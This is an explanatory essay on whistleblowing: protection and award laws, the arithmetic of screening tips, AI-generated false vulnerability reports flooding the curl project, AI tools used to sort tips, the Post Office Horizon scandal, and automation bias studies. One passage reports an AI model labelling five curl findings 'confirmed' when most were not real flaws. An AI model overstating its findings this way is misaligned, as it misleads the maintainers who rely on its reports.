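The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tried instead to reduce the harm from retaliation by letting employees of listed companies claim reinstatement and lost pay if their employer punishes them for reporting suspected securities fraud. Reporting to a supervisor is enough, so the act would have covered Watkins's 2001 memo to Kenneth Lay had it been in force.

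The value of the protection depends on an employee's chance of winning. In the accountant's case, a one in four chance of recovering her whole loss would cut the expected cost of retaliation from $200,000 to $150,000. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined the first three years of claims. Employees won 3.6 per cent of the initial decisions by the Labor Department, and 6.5 per cent of the cases that then went to a hearing. At 3.6 per cent, the accountant's expected cost would fall only to about $193,000. Moberly's figures leave out employees who settled, and some of the claims were surely weak, but the law clearly gave employees little reason to speak up.

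In 2024 the Supreme Court made it easier for whistleblowers to win retaliation claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It ruled that employees must show that their report contributed to the employer's action against them, but need not prove that the employer meant to punish them. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

The European Union also chose protection over payment. Its 2019 directive requires organisations with at least 50 workers to set up a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within about three months. Workers may instead go straight to an authority. An employer that punishes someone who has made a report must prove that it had another reason. The directive does not require awards, so the main reason to report has to be stopping the harm. Member states had until December 2021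 to pass matching laws, but Germany's took effect only in July 2023, three years after Wirecard's collapse. The EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for the delay.

### The SEC's awards

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, someone who voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. The information can come from independent analysis, so an outsider such as Markopolos might qualify today. The act also entitles whistleblowers who suffer retaliation to double back pay, but since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018, only if they have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only the boss, as Watkins did, has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley for protection.

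The SEC's financial year ends on 30 September. National Law Review has compared its awards and enforcement work over four years:

| Year to September | Awards | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | about $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | about $158 million | 348 |

A few very large awards account for much of the variation. One person received nearly $279 million in 2023, and two people shared about $98 million in 2024. In April 2026 the SEC awarded more than $50 million to someone who had helped it early in an investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). The SEC gave awards to 65 people that year, and the average without the largest award was about $1.7 million.

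The award total is a poor guide to how generous the SEC is in a given year, because awards come long after the tips. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that the agency paid whistleblowers $170 million that year, mostly, it seems, for awards it had announced earlier. The steady fall in enforcement matters more to anyone deciding whether to report now, because fewer actions mean fewer sanctions from which to pay awards. The SEC brought 56 per cent fewer enforcement actions in 2026 than in 2023.

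Most people who claim an award do not get one. In 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and refused 275. Some of those refused had sent information that investigators never used, and others had come forward only after officials asked them questions. The refusals are therefore a poor guide to the chances of an insider with good evidence. Even a successful claim may pay nothing, though. One whistleblower saved the staff a lot of time in 2025 but received no money because the SEC had not yet collected any.

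Employers can also raise the risk of reporting by making staff sign agreements. Arnold & Porter (2024) describes an investment adviser that made departing employees state that they had not reported possible violations to any government agency. The SEC brought several cases over such terms in 2024. Its enforcement results for fiscal 2025 included none, according to Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results*.

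### People the laws leave out

Most of these laws protect people who report that someone has broken a rule. The Thiokol engineers were worried about a dangerous decision that may have been legal. Since 1998, British law has protected workers who report a danger to health or safety, even if the danger is legal. American law does this only for some workers. A statute quoted by the Fifth Circuit (2026) in a dispute at Lockheed protects federal contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A similar law covers NASA's contractors, so Roger Boisjoly would be better protected today. California has also passed a law for some employees of AI developers.

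Boisjoly would not receive an award under any of these safety laws, because awards are a share of the money the government recovers. If his warning had stopped the launch, there would have been no accident and no penalty to share. People who prevent a disaster are therefore among the least likely to receive an award.

Legal protection is also weaker for whistleblowers who do secret work. Dana Johnson accused his employer, Raytheon, of punishing him for reporting that it had misled the Navy. In *Johnson v. Raytheon* (2024, on Justia), the appeals court held that judges could not review any part of his claims that depended on the decision to revoke his security clearance, so an employee who needs a clearance to work can lose a career through a decision that no court will examine.

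### Do awards bring out more fraud?

Dyck and colleagues found that employees were the first to expose 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds in their sample, compared with 14 per cent of the frauds in other industries. The government pays for much American healthcare, so employees who expose fraud there can often sue under the False Claims Act.

The difference is large, but healthcare employees may have other advantages. Many handle bills, for example, and can see that a patient never had the treatment on the invoice. Aiyesha Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos addressed this problem in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021) by following the same law over time. American appeal courts have sometimes interpreted the False Claims Act in ways that made private suits more or less rewarding in their regions. Where financial incentives grew, whistleblowers filed more suits. The government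 also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits, and more of them settled.

Awards may also prevent fraud. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies for which the SEC's awards were new with companies where state pension funds owned shares, which meant employees could already seek payment under state laws. They estimated that Dodd-Frank reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 per cent at the companies where awards were new, relative to the others. Because undetected fraud cannot be observed directly, they had to infer some of it from unusual accounts.

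Britain's financial regulators disagreed in 2014 and advised against awards, having found no evidence that American payments had increased the number or quality of reports. But Dodd-Frank awards were then only a few years old, and the studies by Dey and Berger and their colleagues came later. Those studies, together with the collapse of private suits after 1943 and their revival after 1986, are fairly strong evidence that money leads some people to report who would otherwise keep quiet.

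### Does money draw false claims?

Awards that attract honest witnesses may also attract liars and opportunists. Before 1943, some people copied the government's criminal charges into private suits and claimed a share of the money recovered. Congress has since restricted suits based on public information.

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that awards had increased frivolous suits in healthcare. Dey's results also suggest that higher rewards did not mainly attract bad cases, because the government did not join a smaller share of suits when rewards were higher.

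But awards can impose a cost on innocent companies even if they don't lower the average quality of suits. Three-quarters of private suits either continue without the government's help or end when it declines to help, and few of those lead to a settlement. A whistleblower may be right and still lose for lack of proof, but the company has to pay lawyers either way. Courts can make the whistleblower pay the company's legal fees when a case is baseless. Law360's *5th Circuit Affirms Attorney Fee Award Of Over $479,000* (2026) reports that one whistleblower must pay a healthcare company and related businesses $479,656 for "frivolous" claims. The SEC can bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and barred five in 2025.

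Awards could also encourage employees to delay reporting, because a share of the penalties is worth more if the fraud has had time to grow. The SEC reduces this temptation by cutting awards to people who report late. In 2025 it cut eight awards for that reason, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or gained from it.

The hope of payment can also make a true warning easier to dismiss, as it did for the SEC staff who thought Markopolos was after money.

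### Reporting inside the company

Reporting through a company hotline usually does little to reduce an employee's chance of an award, since the SEC may pay more to someone who reported internally first. Sarbanes-Oxley requires listed companies' audit committees, the directors who oversee the accounts, to give employees a way to raise accounting concerns anonymously.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, using records from a firm that runs hotlines. In *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* (2018), they reported that companies with markedly more internal reports over three years had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three, and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements. Many complaints may therefore be a sign that a company is healthy rather than in trouble. However, companies whose employees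 report a lot may also have better managers, so forcing a badly run company to install a hotline might achieve much less.

Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, tested whether hotlines work. For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), he contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with questions about four kinds of alleged misconduct. About one company in five had an obstacle to reporting, such as a faulty phone line or wrong contact details. Most of the other hotlines worked as they should. Soltes could test whether a company received a report, but not whether anyone would have investigated it properly or protected the person who made it.

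## How an authority sorts true warnings from false ones

The right office receives thousands of tips and can't investigate them all. Many will be mistaken, trivial or outside its powers. An official who sets most of them aside may be doing the job well, even though some of the discarded tips are true.

### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose staff read every tip quickly and flag the promising ones for an inquiry. How many of the flagged tips are true depends on the base rate, on the share of true tips that staff flag (the recognition rate) and on the share of false tips that they flag by mistake (the false-alarm rate):

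share of flagged tips that are true = (base rate × recognition rate) ÷ (base rate × recognition rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose an authority receives 1,000 tips, of which 20 are true. Its staff flag 80 per cent of the true tips, or 16, and 10 per cent of the 980 false ones, or 98. Only 16 of the 114 flagged tips, about 14 per cent, are true. The staff are fairly good judges, but false tips outnumber true ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 10 per cent of them produces many false alarms.

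Of the 886 tips that staff set aside, only 4 are true, or about one in 220. An authority that can make 100 inquiries will find about 14 true cases if it investigates flagged tips, but only about 2 if it picks from all the tips at random. Ignoring the 886 is a sensible use of its time, though it is unfair to the four people whose tips were true.

If 2,000 more tips arrive, all false, and staff flag 200 of them, then 16 of the 314 flagged tips are true and 100 inquiries find about 5 true cases. The last column of the table shows the result if the extra tips are as good as the old ones.

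| | 1,000 tips, 20 true | 2,000 false tips added | 2,000 tips added, 40 of them true |
|---|---|---|---|
| True tips flagged | 16 | 16 | 48 |
| False tips flagged | 98 | 298 | 294 |
| Share of flagged tips that are true | 14% | 5% | 14% |
| True cases found in 100 inquiries | about 14 | about 5 | about 14 |
| True tips not investigated | about 6 | about 15 | about 46 |

Good extra tips do no harm to the cases the authority already finds, but an office with no spare time can't use them either.

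After a flood of false tips, getting better at spotting true ones helps little. If staff flagged all 20 true tips, they would find only about 6 cases in 100 inquiries. To get back to 14 cases per 100 inquiries, they would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to about 3.3. They could also check more tips if the first check took less work. A letter to an outside record-keeper, which would have exposed Madoff, takes so little work that an office could send one for each of the 314 flagged tips.

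### Counting the SEC's tips

Whistleblower tips to the SEC more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, but two people account for much of the increase. The table combines counts from the SEC, Mondaq and National Law Review.

| Year to September | Whistleblower tips | From the same two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12,322 | – | – |
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about 11,400 |
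| 2024 | about 24,980 | over 14,000 | under 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | – | – |

Everyone except the two filers sent roughly a third more tips in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that genuine use of the programme grew. Lawyers writing on Mondaq had concluded from the 2024 figures that it had levelled off. The 2026 total is hard to interpret without knowing how many tips came from the two filers.

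Staff can fairly quickly set aside thousands of tips from two known senders, but the same number sent under thousands of different names would be much harder to deal with.

In 2025 the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals, nearly 19 per cent more than the year before, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Whistleblower tips were only part of that total. But tips to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, fell by 47 to 1,697 that year, according to Whistleblower Network News in *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025*.

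The SEC's 348 enforcement actions in 2026 equal 1.3 per cent of its 26,000 tips, but that figure does not measure how often tips succeed. Sixty-six of the actions were against companies that had failed to file required reports, which the SEC can see without a tip. Another 47 followed up earlier cases, for example by barring people a court had already convicted. The remaining 235 could have begun with an inspection, another agency or a tip from years before. A hundred tips may also concern the same fraud.

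The SEC has brought fewer actions while tips have increased. Staff may have less time for each tip, but the SEC's leaders say they chose to focus on more serious cases. In 2025 the agency also closed 1,095 investigations without taking action, so even a warning that leads to an investigation often ends without a charge.

### Accusations from public data

The Department of Justice has less freedom to ignore warnings, because it must investigate every suit that a private person files under the False Claims Act. There were 980 such suits in the year to September 2024 and 1,297 the next year, both records, and more than 780 had followed by May 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Data Mining Is Changing FCA Enforcement*. Over 45 per cent of the suits since the start of the 2024 financial year came from data miners, outside investigators who search public records, often with AI, for patterns that might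 indicate fraud, in the hope of an award.

An unusual pattern is weak evidence by itself. A list of the 1 per cent of 50,000 clinics with the strangest bills will contain 500 clinics even if all 50,000 are honest. Some will have strange bills because they treat rare diseases or unusually sick patients.

Lawyers who defend companies told Law360 that complaints have also become longer. Scott Marrah of the firm Reed Smith said that accusations that once took up a paragraph now run to 10 or 20 pages with citations (Bantz, *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave*, 2026). He thought AI had clearly helped write them. Another defence lawyer said that they take longer to rebut. Gejaa Gobena, a former federal fraud prosecutor, thought the government was "getting overwhelmed". Lawyers who represent whistleblowers are more hopeful, and told Jarvis (2026) that the surge of AI-assisted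 tips may eventually produce "compelling" cases. Both groups earn their living from these disputes, and we can't tell from their impressions what share of the new accusations is true.

In April 2026 the US Department of Justice invited data miners to meet and explain why their signals "reliably correlate to fraud", according to National Law Review's *US Department of Justice Announces New Initiative for Data Miners*. It promised to give priority to those who check their findings and consider innocent explanations. The meetings are voluntary, so a careless data miner can skip them and file a suit. The department has also encouraged its prosecutors to have more whistleblower suits dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026). Sorting warnings by the sender's record saves time, but it disadvantages an insider who only ever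 reports once.

### The flood at curl

Software projects offer clearer evidence of how AI affects incoming warnings, because a developer can run the code to check whether a reported flaw is real. curl, a free data-transfer tool with billions of installations, began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019. Until about 2024, more than 15 per cent of the reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5 per cent did, according to Root.cz's *Vývojáři jsou zahlcení*. About a fifth of the 2025 reports were obviously faulty AI output.

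Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, showed a false report in his 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The report described a crash in a function that did not exist and included invented output from a debugging tool as evidence.

Stenberg tried several ways to keep such reports out, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Naming them publicly helped only a little. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 because it had decided that rewards gave people too strong a motive to invent problems.

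By April the false reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that curl was receiving reports about twice as fast as in 2025, and that the share describing real vulnerabilities had returned to 15 or 16 per cent. Ending the payments may have helped, but AI tools had also improved.

Even so, the developers were more overloaded than before. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and good ones take longer than bad ones. Several people often report the same flaw because they use the same tools. Stenberg announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that from 26 October less serious flaws would go to a public list, where anyone could help assess them. On 5 November a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one message, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). The service rated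 44 of them low in severity. In effect, curl had moved from the second column of the table above to the third.

Other projects have had similar trouble. In May Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of duplicates. GitHub, a site where developers share code, now requires a working demonstration of any flaw reported to it, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

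An authority could make a similar rule by demanding documents with every tip. Suppose this cut the false-alarm rate in the illustration from 10 per cent to 2, but also cut the recognition rate from 80 per cent to 50, because many honest people have no documents. With 1,000 tips, the authority would find 10 true cases instead of 14. After the flood of false tips, it would find 10 instead of 5 and need only about 70 inquiries. A flood can therefore make a strict rule worthwhile, but the rule would still reject half of the honest warnings. The Thiokol engineers had no test results for the temperature they feared, so their warning might well have been rejected.

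Slow or careless screening can also drive away the best witnesses. Shubham Shah, an experienced security researcher, told Help Net Security that he no longer expected to send his best work to programmes that could not tell him from someone with no credibility. If others do the same, the share of warnings that are true will fall further.

### Using AI to read the tips

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders warned that AI would help the SEC's staff process tips but might also multiply the number they receive, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The SEC Whistleblower Program Is Dominating Regulatory Enforcement* (2024).

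The SEC (2026) reports that it now uses AI in enforcement. A new working group on frauds against ordinary investors uses data analysis and AI, which the agency calls "Super Intelligence." The group has reviewed numerous tips and complaints, and its work has led to more than a dozen new investigations. A separate new office uses AI to look for anomalies and speed up document review.

That description doesn't make clear whether software or staff decide which tips to examine first. A dozen investigations may be a good result, but to judge it we would need to know how many true tips the group missed and how many of the cases its staff would have found without AI. No authority appears to have published a test of how accurately AI sorts its tips.

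Some anecdotal evidence points to false alarms. Marrah, a defence lawyer, told Law360 that two of his clients had recently received government subpoenas based on AI analysis that lacked context. In one case, he said, officials had misread data that made his client look unusual. They accepted the company's explanation and the investigation appears to have ended, but the company still had to respond to the subpoena. The government may see the cases differently.

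Missed warnings are harder to measure than false alarms, because nobody investigates the tips an authority discards. Staff could investigate a random sample, but in the illustration only one discarded tip in 220 is true. If they used 20 of their 100 inquiries this way, they would probably find nothing and conclude, wrongly, that they were missing nothing. They could test the software with less work by mixing in old tips that proved true, with names and dates changed, and counting how many it flags.

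### When the next failure is unlike the last

That test would still overrate software trained on past cases, which learns to flag tips that share features with earlier true ones. Suppose that 18 of the 20 true tips describe familiar frauds and the other two describe something new. If the software flags 16 of the familiar ones and neither of the new ones, its recognition rate is still 80 per cent. That figure doesn't show that the software misses new kinds of failure.

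The records the software learns from can also be wrong. An authority knows a tip was true if it led to a case, but a tip that staff rejected too quickly may look like a false one. Software trained before 2008 on records that included Markopolos's 2001 complaint, which the New York office turned down after a day, would have learned to treat such complaints as worthless. Software trained on BaFin's records would have learned to suspect critics who bet against Wirecard.

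People also misjudge tips, but they don't all misjudge the same ones. The SEC's Boston office understood Markopolos's 2005 submission, while its New York office did not. If every office used the same software, a true warning that it ranked too low would be missed everywhere. One precaution would be to remove every example of one kind of fraud, such as Ponzi schemes, from the training records and test whether the software still flags tips about it. Another would be to keep some human readers who do not see the software's ranking.

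Evidence from software flaws is only indirect, because the AI was looking for problems rather than sorting reports. In May 2026 an Anthropic model called Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. The project's security team accepted one, judged another to be an ordinary bug, and found that the other three were limits already described in curl's documentation. Stenberg said that AI tools had found new examples of known kinds of flaw but no new kind, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026). He was talking about one heavily checked program, and AI may do better elsewhere.

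A general language model may be less limited than software trained only on old tips, since it can follow an argument about a kind of fraud the authority has never seen. But a false tip can also be well argued. Clear writing and careful citations used to show that someone had put effort into an accusation, and anyone can now produce both with AI.

### Help for the insider

AI can also help people who know about wrongdoing but struggle to describe it clearly in writing. A hospital clerk may know that certain bills are false without knowing which rule they break or which agency enforces it. A chatbot can put the events in order, explain what an investigator will ask and suggest where to send the report. This gives an honest tip that would have confused staff a better chance of getting through.

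Some insiders already use chatbots in this way. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, reports in *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) that several people had contacted it on ChatGPT's recommendation. The number of people who contacted the group rose by 268 per cent in 2025, though the group doesn't attribute the whole increase to AI.

The group is worried about what whistleblowers reveal to chatbots. A lawyer at the firm Outten & Golden says that courts can order prompts and answers to be handed over, and that an employer could use an AI's mistakes to discredit a whistleblower. Officials can be careless with secrets too. The SEC says one of its former attorneys secretly recorded a whistleblower interview and had an unapproved AI service transcribe it.

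AI may help officials most by reading every tip and linking those about the same company, as nobody at the SEC did with the complaints about Madoff. In the illustration, a flagged tip has a 14 per cent chance of being true. Suppose someone with no connection to the first sender then makes the same accusation, and such a report is eight times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false. The chance rises to about 57 per cent, which justifies a serious inquiry. But if both people ran the same AI tool on the same public data, the second tip adds almost no evidence.

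## The Post Office Horizon case: a computer's record against people's word

Unlike the critics of Madoff, Enron and Wirecard, who had to make officials doubt a company's managers, the people who ran Britain's post offices had to make managers, and then courts, doubt a computer. Between 1999 and early 2002 the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in all its branches. The Japanese technology company Fujitsu supplied and ran Horizon, which was ordinary software with no AI. When it showed that money was missing, the Post Office held the person running the branch responsible.

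The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on evidence from Horizon. Prosecutors charged at least 50 to 60 others without winning a conviction. Many thousands more were held responsible for losses that did not exist. Thirteen people killed themselves because of false shortfalls, according to their families. The inquiry could not establish the cause of those deaths but regards the link as a real possibility.

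### How a fault looked like theft

Self-employed operators, known as subpostmasters, run most branches, often alongside a shop. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery. At the end of every trading period of four or five weeks, it worked out how much cash the branch should hold:

expected cash = opening cash + cash received − cash paid out

The operator then counted the notes and coins. Suppose a branch starts with £12,000, takes £30,000 from customers, pays out £28,000 and receives a delivery of £8,000 in banknotes. It should hold £22,000. If a fault records the delivery twice, Horizon shows £30,000. The operator counts £22,000, so the branch appears to be £8,000 short, just as it would if someone had stolen the money.

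One fault in Horizon, the Dalmellington bug, was named after a Scottish branch and could record a single transfer of cash several times. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court judgment on Horizon's reliability, describes a similar case. An operator named Latif, whom the Post Office had trusted to train others, moved £2,000 from one terminal to another, and the money disappeared from his accounts. The Post Office replied that this could not have happened if he had followed the right steps, but the judge believed Latif.

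The Post Office expected operators to make up shortfalls from their own money. Some could not pay but needed to balance the books before starting the next period, so they signed accounts declaring cash they did not have. Prosecutors could charge that as false accounting, even if no money was missing.

According to the inquiry, many innocent people pleaded guilty because a conviction for theft from a post office usually meant immediate prison, while a plea to false accounting would probably bring a suspended or community sentence. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, faced a charge of stealing £36,000 and pleaded guilty to false accounting. Anyone at the Post Office who wondered whether Horizon worked could take pleas like hers as confirmation that it did.

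### Why an operator could not prove it

Operators could see their own transactions for a limited time, but they could not see Fujitsu's records of faults, which contained much of what a defendant needed. Fujitsu had grown used to recurring faults, much as NASA had to damaged seals. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that one problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". In some cases, visiting engineers or the Post Office's own auditors had watched a fault happen and ruled out a mistake by the operator, yet Fujitsu still recorded the cause as user error. Its staff sometimes debated whether to tell the Post Office or the operators about faults.

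Hamilton and many other operators say the Post Office's helpline told them nobody else was having such trouble. Helpline staff may have believed this, but operators had no way to check it.

At the trial in 2019 the Post Office's barrister suggested that an operator was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money through a Horizon fault. The judge disagreed, but even if faults had been that rare, they could still have caused a large share of the shortfalls. In an invented example, 10,000 branches balance their accounts 12 times a year, and a fault creates a false shortfall in one balance out of 10,000. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 12, half of all the shortfalls are false, although Horizon is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

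A court therefore needed to compare how often faults and thefts caused shortfalls, and only the Post Office and Fujitsu had the records to do so. With 12 false shortfalls among 10,000 branches, an honest operator would also be unlikely to know another victim.

Williams found that some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon's launch that it could show false losses. He also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known this. The Post Office brought the prosecutions itself in England and Wales until 2013, so the supposed victim also investigated the crime and decided what to disclose to the accused.

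### The operators find each other

Alan Bates ran a branch in Craig-y-Don in Wales until the Post Office ended his contract in 2003, after he refused to accept liability for shortfalls. He kept looking for others in the same position. In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published Rebecca Thomson's investigation, which told the stories of seven operators. That September operators formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, led by Bates.

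The article also helped get members of parliament involved. James Arbuthnot, in *CW@60* (2026), recalls that a local councillor told him about Hamilton, who lived in his constituency, and mentioned Thomson's work. He learned that Tony Collins, another Computer Weekly journalist, had put Thomson onto the story. Collins had persuaded Arbuthnot years earlier that the Ministry of Defence had wrongly blamed two dead pilots for a helicopter crash, so he thought the new story worth pursuing. He also found Hamilton "the most believable person in the world".

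Arbuthnot was right, but a reporter's past success and a defendant's manner are weak evidence about software. An equally honest operator who came across badly, or whose MP had never met Collins, might have made no headway.

Under pressure from Arbuthnot and other MPs, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012 to examine the complaints. In July 2013 they reported that they had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, a finding the Post Office welcomed, but they also disclosed that two defects had affected 76 branches. Within days a barrister advising the Post Office, Simon Clarke, warned that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office soon stopped prosecuting almost entirely. The operators already convicted did not learn of Clarke's advice until 2020.

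Second Sight then examined individual complaints for a mediation scheme, but the Post Office would not give it full access to the prosecution files. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed the firm and closed the scheme, and its head of legal wrote a threatening letter to Computer Weekly, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* (2026). As at Enron and Wirecard, the accused institution had chosen its own investigator. Second Sight did find faults, but the Post Office could still end its work.

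### The engineer and the judge

Richard Roll, who had worked on Horizon support at Fujitsu in the system's early years, told the BBC programme Panorama in 2015 that Fujitsu's engineers could change a branch's accounts remotely without the operator knowing. The Post Office had publicly denied that this was possible, and only an insider could have contradicted it with authority. His account mattered because, if someone outside the branch could alter the record, the record alone could not show what the operator had done.

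Bates and about 550 other operators sued. Fraser held one trial on their contracts and another on Horizon. During the second, the Post Office asked him to step down as judge. He refused, but the application delayed the trial by weeks. Fujitsu tried to keep its remote access to branch accounts from the court until shortly before the trial. Roll's evidence revealed that access, and Fraser thought Fujitsu might not have fully informed even the Post Office. Thousands of fault records arrived in September 2019, after the trial had ended.

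In his judgment of 16 December 2019, Fraser decided that the first version of Horizon was not robust and that the version introduced in 2010, though better, did not justify the Post Office's confidence in it. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". He listed 29 bugs, errors and defects, and the Post Office's own expert accepted 11. At least five of the 29 could not have affected branch accounts, according to Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), but others had lasted for years, including one that created false discrepancies between 2000 and 2010.

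Some errors in the accounts came from manual entry rather than bugs. Operators who sold lottery tickets on separate terminals had to copy the sales into Horizon by hand, and the Post Office sent out corrections when the two did not match. The corrections were worth £22.8 million in 2007 and less than £1 million in 2012, the year the Post Office introduced an automatic feed. The judge held that the feed fixed a weakness in Horizon and rejected the idea that it fixed a problem of careless operators. That seems fair, though corrections had already fallen to £4.5 million in 2011, so the feed cannot explain most of the drop.

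The Post Office settled with the operators for about £58 million, most of which went on their legal costs. It had spent more than £100 million of public money on the dispute, according to Computer Weekly. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's, and in 2024 Parliament overturned most of the rest by statute. By the end of September 2026 Horizon claimants had received about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

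Police are waiting for the rest of the inquiry's report before they recommend charges. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible publication date and described even that as unlikely.

### A computer presumed right

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until about the time Horizon reached the branches, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer was operating properly before a court could rely on its records. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government.

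The presumption that a computer was working correctly is rebuttable. The Expert Witness Institute explains that if a defendant shows the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it worked. Defendants in the Horizon cases needed Fujitsu's fault records to raise that doubt, but nobody had to take those records seriously until the doubt had been raised.

Returning to the old rule would also have drawbacks. The UK government has warned that making prosecutors prove every device works could slow down fraud trials, which can involve thousands of digital documents, and cases of rape and serious sexual assault, which often depend on digital evidence. In *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), the barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists proposed instead that the party relying on a computer's record should first have to disclose known bugs,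 error logs and audits of the system. Those disclosures would have helped Hamilton far more than a certificate that Horizon was working, which the Post Office would probably have supplied.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, which closed that April. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, including evidence from AI, and excluding evidence that a device merely records. That line may be hard to draw in a case like Horizon, where the software generated the expected total but a delivery entered twice looks like a simple record.

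The government does not appear to have published a response by late 2026, and the presumption still applies. Meanwhile, the Home Office announced in *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* (July 2026) that police would use AI to sort and summarise evidence, including material that could help the defence. After pilots, all forces are due to use the summarising tools in 2027. Rebecca Smart, a criminal lawyer quoted in Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process*, warned of a "computer says no" culture in which people treat flawed results as neutral and unchallengeable.

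### Do people overrule a wrong AI?

Experiments give some support to that worry. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
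|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the top group had only five radiologists, and even they followed bad advice more than half the time. Nobody read the same X-rays without suggestions, so some of these errors might have happened anyway.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) did include unaided judgements. It gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised this by about 3 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model, which should have shown them that its reasons were poor. Their accuracy still fell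 by 9 points, and the difference between the two falls was small enough to be due to chance.

Training does not seem to remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. All the doctors received a chatbot's advice on six cases, but the researchers had put errors into three of the answers given to half of them. The doctors who received the errors scored 73 per cent on average, and the others 85 per cent.

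In other experiments, people trusted AI too little. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave 180 radiologists predictions from a system more accurate than most of them. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that the predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on its forecasts, even after seeing it do better than a person.

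These results are compatible. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw ten good suggestions before the first bad one, while Dietvorst's participants had already seen the algorithm make mistakes. Judges and jurors in the Horizon cases were closer to the radiologists' position. They rarely heard of any mistake the system had made, because Fujitsu's fault records stayed out of court.

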